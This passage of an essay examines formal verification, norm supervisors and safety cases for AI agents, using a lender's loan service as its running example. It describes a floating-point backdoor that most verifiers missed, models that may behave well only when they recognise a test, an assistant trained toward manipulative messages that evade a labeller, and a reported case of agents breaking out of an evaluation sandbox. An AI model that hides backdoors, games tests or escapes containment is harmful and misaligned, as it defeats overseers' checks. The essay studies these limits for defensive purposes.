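The first check takes time proportional to the size of the set of facts and rules. The second takes longer but still runs in polynomial time. Neufeld proves that each check returns either actions that comply by its own definition or no actions.

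The logic can also handle exceptions. For example, a driver must not proceed at a red light but may turn right if it is safe, even though turning right counts as proceeding. The permission prevents the prover from treating a safe right turn as a violation.

If no action complies, the supervisor chooses a "lesser evil". In the second version, it counts the violations that each action would cause and keeps the actions with the fewest. Suppose the loan service must decide today, must not approve at high risk, and must not refuse without giving reasons. The risk is high and the reasons are not ready. Approving, refusing and waiting each violate one norm, so the supervisor keeps all three and the service picks the one with the highest learned value. If approvals earn the most reward, the service grants the high-risk loan.

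The lender can prevent this by adding a second rule that approval violates, so that approval counts as two violations. Neufeld uses this technique to give one norm priority over another. But the choice can then depend on how the norms are written. In Deontic STAIRS, a single duty to log an incident and alert the user was equivalent to two separate duties, whereas the supervisor counts one violation if the combined duty is broken and two if both separate duties are.

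### What the supervisor cannot foresee

The supervisor uses only the agent's current observations and basic knowledge of how its environment works. This makes it easier to apply than methods that need a model of the agent and its environment, but it can prevent only immediate violations. If the loan service has thirty days to decide, waiting does not violate the duty until the last day. The supervisor would therefore not intervene until day thirty, when it might be too late to collect the documents for a proper decision. If the duty has no deadline, the supervisor would never have to intervene.

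The supervisor also cannot protect the applicant's right to a review, because it can remove the service's actions but cannot add a way for the applicant to request one. Any method that only filters actions has this limit.

Supervision can make the agent's learned values misleading. Each value is an estimate of the reward from an action, assuming the agent follows its original policy afterwards, but the supervisor may block a later step of that policy. In one of Neufeld's games, a merchant collects wood and ore to take to market and should avoid areas where bandits attack. A merchant trained without this norm might walk towards a dangerous area because the most profitable route goes through it. If the supervisor blocks the last step into that area, the merchant could turn back, then keep retrying the same route because it still has the highest value, and never reach the market.

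Planning the whole route with a temporal formula also has problems. Neufeld adds a norm that a merchant who enters a dangerous area must negotiate, and a rule that handing over goods counts as negotiating. Neufeld worked out by hand how the merchant would behave under formulas derived from these norms. A formula that requires full compliance keeps the merchant near home, because every route to the market passes through a dangerous area. If the formula leaves out the duty to avoid danger, the best route goes through two dangerous areas, although the merchant should enter dangerous areas only when necessary.

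Neufeld therefore also uses the supervisor during training, in a method called norm-guided reinforcement learning. The agent has two objectives: performing its original task and avoiding penalties for breaking norms. Its learned values can then reflect the penalty for a violation several steps ahead, which would give the merchant a reason to choose a safer route from the start. But a penalty during training does not guarantee that the agent will avoid the violation later.

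In experiments with the merchant game and two versions of Pac-Man, Neufeld found both training with norms and filtering actions "effective, albeit flawed", and concluded that they work best together. Training can steer the agent away from situations where every action is a violation, and the filter can stop some of the violations the agent would still commit. More recently, *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) presents an end-to-end pipeline for such agents.

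## Where the guarantee ends for trained and partly specified systems

The theorem prover in the Normative Supervisor draws its conclusions from facts about the agent's situation, but those facts are not themselves proved. If the software that supplies them reports a high risk as low, the supervisor allows the loan. A proof can also stop applying later, when training selects a model or engineers deploy it. Much of what a language-model agent does also has no specification on which to base a proof.

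### Who decides that a message is manipulative

*Formal Raising* proposes checking an AI system's candidate actions against explicit ethical properties, both during training and in use. Most properties have a priority, such as 100 for protecting life and 50 for truthfulness. To compare two actions, a short program finds the highest priority at which they violate different numbers of properties and selects the action with fewer violations at that priority. A few properties, such as non-discrimination, are strict. The program rejects an action that violates a strict property if some alternative violates none of them.

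In one example, an assistant advising a user has two candidate replies. The first puts misleading emotional pressure on the user. The second sets out the facts, makes a recommendation and leaves the decision to the user. The first may violate both autonomy (priority 70) and non-manipulation (priority 60), while the second violates neither. The program therefore prefers the second, without needing a special rule to separate good persuasion from bad.

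The program receives each action as a record of yes-or-no values, such as whether the action violates autonomy, and a person or another program has to fill in the record. *Formal Raising* acknowledges that a formally correct decision may be inappropriate if this step classifies a manipulative reply as harmless. The record in the printed code has no field for manipulation, so the program would have to decide this case on autonomy alone.

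If the labelling software misses the emotional pressure, both replies have clean records, and the program reports that the properties do not settle the choice. *Formal Raising* allows a higher layer to make it by asking a person, adding properties or using a non-ethical objective. If a lender's assistant uses sales as that objective, it may well send the manipulative reply, even though every step after the labelling was correct.

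The cut-off for high risk raised a similar problem, but a reviewer could read the number 80 and object to it. If a neural network labels the messages, the reviewer has no definition of manipulation to read, and the lender can only estimate how often the labels are wrong. Suppose the assistant drafts 1,000 manipulative messages in a year and the network catches 95% of them. About 50 are sent without a label, yet the formula "the service never sends a message labelled manipulative" is true all year. The error rate may also rise if the labels affect training, because an assistant that is rewarded for sales and penalised only for labelled messages is trained towards messages that sell without being labelled.

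### Many models pass the same tests

The LowRisk specification left the credit rule to the developer, who might have chosen an income threshold. With a learned credit model, training determines the rule instead. The lender's specification is then a set of tests, such as 90% accuracy on 10,000 past loans, which many different models can pass.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, called a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that perform equally well on held-out data from the training domain. They found underspecification in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing, clinical risk prediction and genomics, and showed that the resulting models can behave very differently in deployment.

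Suppose nearly all the self-employed people in a lender's records had high incomes and repaid their loans. One model might learn to rely on income and another on self-employment. They would agree on almost every past loan, but the second could approve a self-employed applicant with a very low income without anyone having chosen that behavior.

In refinement terms, the tests are the specification, and every model that passes them is an implementation. The tests guarantee that a norm is met only if all of those models satisfy it. A test of average accuracy guarantees hardly any prohibitions, because a model can be right about 90% of past loans and still approve some high-risk ones. Retraining can also produce a different model that passes the tests, so if the lender retrains every month, any check on last month's model has to be repeated.

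A model might also behave differently because it recognises a test. If it behaves well only then, it passes the same tests as a model that always behaves well. In guidelines published in September 2026, OpenAI asked developers to track whether models recognise tests and to set thresholds that block further progress, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

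### How large a network verifiers can handle

One response is to verify only the network that training produced, not the other models. The lender states a condition on the inputs and a condition on the output, such as "if the debt is more than six times the income, the output is high risk". A verifier then tries to prove that the output condition holds for every possible applicant who meets the input condition, including those who do not resemble anyone in the records.

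A tiny network illustrates two of the main techniques. It takes two inputs, *a* and *b*, each between 0 and 1, computes max(0, *a* − *b*) in one neuron and max(0, *b* − *a*) in another, and outputs the sum of the two neurons' values. We want to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5.

1. *Bounding.* Each neuron's value is between 0 and 1, so the sum is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose.
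2. *Splitting.* If *a* ≥ *b*, the second neuron is 0 and the sum is at most 1. If *a* < *b*, the first neuron is 0 and the sum is again at most 1. The property holds in both cases, which completes the proof.

Every neuron that needs splitting can double the number of cases, so verifying large networks can take a great deal of computation. Good tools avoid most of the splitting by computing tighter bounds.

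Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe thirteen such tools and 3,618 problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines bounding and splitting on graphics processors. The networks varied greatly in size:

| Benchmark | Task | Parameters | Inputs that can vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC-ReLU | Stability of a controller | 275 | 6 |
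| safeNLP | Sentence classification | 4,000 | 30 |
| ACAS Xu | Collision detection | 13,000 | 5 |
| ViT | Image recognition with small transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
| CIFAR-100 | Image classification | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 |
| VGGNet16 | Image classification | 138 million | 150,000 |

The largest network was VGGNet16, which had 18 problems and a total time limit of six hours. A network's inclusion by the organisers doesn't mean that any tool solved its problems. The transformers in the ViT benchmark have fewer than 80,000 parameters, while large language models, which are also transformers, have billions.

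The properties are often narrow too. A typical problem is to determine whether any sufficiently small change to one image can alter its classification, and a proof for that image does not cover other images. A lender with a small credit network is better placed than one with a language model, because a network with a few thousand parameters and thirty inputs is within the range of sizes in the competition, and the lender can state conditions that cover whole groups of applicants.

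The competition's new specification format, VNN-LIB 2.0, can also express properties that involve several runs of the same network. A lender could use this to require the same output for any two applicants who differ only in their recorded gender. Priya and Rao's formulas for COMPAS and the loan data lacked this comparison. The requirement would still allow a network to infer gender from other inputs, such as occupation, and treat people differently on that basis.

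The lender also has to trust the verifier. Ladner and colleagues explain that the correct answer to a competition problem is generally unknown in advance. A tool earns 10 points for a right answer and loses 150 for a wrong one, but when tools disagree, the organisers reject a claimed proof only if another tool produces a valid counterexample. The second-place tool, vibecheck, was developed over two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. Its proofs, like any verifier's, depend on its code being correct.

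### The network that runs is not the network in the proof

Verifiers usually prove properties of a network as a function on real numbers, but computers run it in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds the result of each operation. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) shows that a property correctly proved for the real-valued network can fail for the floating-point one. Going from the real-valued network to the floating-point one resembles a refinement step without a proof that the concrete system respects the abstract one.

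The order of additions matters because of rounding. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, 2⁵³ + 1 has no exact representation, and the usual rounding rule rounds it to 2⁵³. Subtracting 2⁵³ then leaves 0, whereas subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. The order in which a network adds its numbers can depend on the processor, the software library and how many inputs the program handles at once, and it can change from one run to the next.

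Szász and colleagues used this to hide a backdoor in a network that recognises handwritten digits. They added a neuron that computes 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which is 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic. This value determines whether the backdoor changes the network's answers. One version classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic.

Three other backdoors depended on the order of additions. One of them, run in PyTorch on a graphics processor, gave an accuracy of 0.11% when the program classified one image at a time and 98.11% when it classified ten together.

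They then ran eight verifiers, in ten configurations, on the first 100 test images. A verifier that covered every way of running the network should not have certified any of these images as safe from misclassification.

| Backdoor | Configurations that missed it |
|---|---|
| Precision | 10 of 10 |
| Order of additions, easy to detect | 0 of 10 |
| Order of additions, harder | 6 of 10 |
| Order of additions, hardest | 10 of 10 |

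Szász and colleagues did not see the hardest backdoor activate in any of the eight environments they tried, so the last row covers orders that could occur, not ones they observed. They attribute the four successes in the row above to luck, because they proved that these methods give no guarantee across all orders. One of the verifiers tested, β-CROWN, is part of the method used by the 2026 competition's winner.

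The experiment used sabotaged networks, so it does not measure how often an ordinary network violates its guarantee. In an ordinary network, rounding usually changes a decision only when the output is close to the boundary between two answers. A lender that trains its own model may accept that risk, but one that buys a model from a supplier has to consider sabotage.

Szász and colleagues do not offer a verifier that solves the problem, and they expect a solution to need strong assumptions about the environment. For example, a verifier's bounds also hold for the deployed network if the order of additions is fixed and the verifier uses the same order, precision and rounding. The lender would then have to repeat the check after any change that affected the order, perhaps even an update to a software library.

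The competition's organisers faced the same difficulty when deciding which counterexamples were valid. Earlier editions allowed small violations of the stated constraints, so one tool could prove a property while another found an acceptable counterexample to it. In 2026, the organisers required inputs to satisfy the constraints exactly and recomputed the outputs with one fixed version of the software. If an output met the conditions for a counterexample only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool received its points, but the counterexample could not overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that no such rule can settle borderline cases for every implementation.

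Engineers may also change the network on purpose after verifying it, for example by quantising it, which means storing its numbers with fewer bits to make it smaller and faster. Suppose a lender's risk score is 0.26 times an applicant's debt as a percentage of income, and the service refuses applicants who score 80 or more. Someone whose debt is 310% of income scores 80.6. If quantisation rounds 0.26 to 0.25, the score drops to 77.5 and the service approves the loan. The lender therefore needs to verify the quantised network.

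Quantisation can also make verification easier. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as a promising alternative, because its rounding error has a known bound. Fixed-point numbers are in effect integers, so adding them in any order gives the same total as long as the total stays within range.

Fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on new data, also invalidates the old proof, and the new model can differ from the old one by more than rounding error. *Formal Raising* cites 2024 work by Qi and colleagues, which found that fine-tuning can weaken a language model's safety even when users do not intend it to.

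### Agents that nobody has fully specified

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as reading files, sending messages or making payments through software tools. Suppose the lender replaces its loan service with such an agent. The six-state specification still describes how an application moves towards a decision, but not what the agent writes to applicants, which records it searches, or how it answers a question about a divorce settlement.

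The lender could write a specification that permits every sequence of messages and tool calls. Every agent would refine it, so proving refinement would rule nothing out. A useful specification has to exclude some behaviour, but for most of what the agent does, nobody knows how to state what to exclude without also excluding useful work.

*Formal Raising* considers the verification of arbitrary language-model internals unrealistic with current techniques. It recommends specifying the parts around the model, such as tool calls, memory operations and safety-critical decisions. One of its rules requires authorisation before a dangerous action, in a notation based on PSL, a language for specifying hardware:

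always (dangerous_action → authorized).

A separate state machine makes *authorized* true only after a valid human authorisation. The paper does not specify when *authorized* becomes false again. If it never does, an employee who authorises one payment of €5,000 has authorised every later payment. The lender should tie each authorisation to one application and one amount, and cancel it after use.

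Another rule says that assistance should follow within two steps of a threat to life. The printed formula uses the operator next_a[1..2], which in standard PSL requires assistance at both steps, so an agent that helped only at the first step would violate it. The operator next_e, which requires assistance in at least one of the two steps, fits the stated purpose better. The paper presents the formula as an illustration and notes that the exact encoding depends on the version of PSL.

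*Formal Raising* also suggests that a language model could draft such rules from policy documents. Tools would check the drafts for contradictions and redundancy, and human experts would approve them. This could produce more rules, but the agent would still be free to do anything the rules don't cover.

### Safety cases in place of proof

Developers have begun to collect other kinds of evidence for the remaining behaviour. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases.

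In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before developers continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an aspiration. It acknowledges that they are difficult to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power because each level of capability brings new complexity.

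According to The Indian Express, the guidelines ask for three kinds of safeguard:

| Safeguard | Examples |
|---|---|
| Alignment training | Review the training data, and penalise models that exploit flaws in their tests |
| Containment | Attack the isolated environments, or sandboxes, in which agents run to find weaknesses, and keep records of agents' actions that nobody can alter |
| Monitoring | Watch for misaligned actions as they happen, and pause a run automatically before it causes harm |

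*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes how OpenAI would review the argument. Another member of the team looks for flaws in it and writes a dissenting report with an independent assessment of the risk. The people responsible for the training run have to reply. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the safety case, and any one of them can veto the run.

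The dissenting report serves a similar purpose to a model checker's search for a counterexample. A model checker that covers every state and finds none has proved the property, but a colleague reviewing an argument may miss a hole in it. Many of the assumptions also concern facts that can change during training. If someone discovers a new weakness in the sandbox, an argument that was convincing last week may fail, and the guidelines require a plan for pausing every affected run.

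These guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) stated that the company had introduced safety cases, and that a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use and from there to the public. This is OpenAI's own account of its practice. 卜 reports that the guidelines do provide for auditors with enough access to test whether a safety case is valid.

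### A verified checker around an unverified agent

Supporters of formal methods can reply that a proof does not have to cover the learned part. *Formal Raising*, for example, recommends specifying interfaces and tool calls. The lender puts a small conventional program, a checker, between the agent and its tools, and verifies the checker assuming that the agent may request anything at any time. A prohibition that holds for every possible sequence of requests also holds for whatever sequence the agent produces.

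A checker for loan payments could store each authorisation an employee gives, with the application and the exact amount. When the agent requests a payment, the checker would look for a matching authorisation. If it found one, it would delete the authorisation and make the payment. Otherwise it would block the request.

The property to prove is that each payment has its own earlier authorisation. It holds at the start, when there have been no payments. A blocked request changes nothing. A successful request adds one payment and uses up one authorisation, so no later payment can reuse it. These cases cover every step, so the property is an invariant.

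The proof does not depend on the agent's weights, so the property holds for an agent with any number of parameters and still holds after retraining, quantisation or fine-tuning. Rounding errors in the agent cannot break it, and the checker can avoid its own by storing amounts in whole cents. For prohibitions on definite actions, proving the property this way avoids most of the problems with learned models described above.

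Obligations need more than a filter, because a filter only blocks actions and an agent can break an obligation by doing nothing. The lender can add a timer that sends every undecided application to an employee on day 25. The lender can then prove that each application reaches either a decision or an employee, but a decision on the applications sent to an employee still depends on that employee. If conventional software provides the form for requesting a review and puts each request in a queue for human reviewers, applicants can exercise their right to ask for a review regardless of what the agent does.

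The checker does not cover what the agent says. It can confirm that a letter goes to the right applicant and contains a field for the reasons, but not that the reasons are true or that the letter avoids emotional pressure. Checking for emotional pressure would require a judgement about manipulation, probably from another learned model.

The guarantee also does not cover the agent's influence on the people who give authorisations. If the agent writes the summary that an employee reads before authorising a loan, a misleading summary can lead the employee to authorise one that is far too risky. The payment matches an authorisation, so the invariant still holds. The lender could reduce this problem by showing the employee the original documents, but the agent would then save less time.

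Finally, the proof assumes that the agent can reach the tools only through the checker. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI concluded that sandboxing alone is not enough to contain highly capable models. It now regards training frontier models without live internet access as responsible. It also isolates them with several layers of software and network controls, and has teams of its strongest models try to escape. A lender would need similar evidence that its agent cannot reach the payment system by another route, such as a password in a file the agent is allowed to read.
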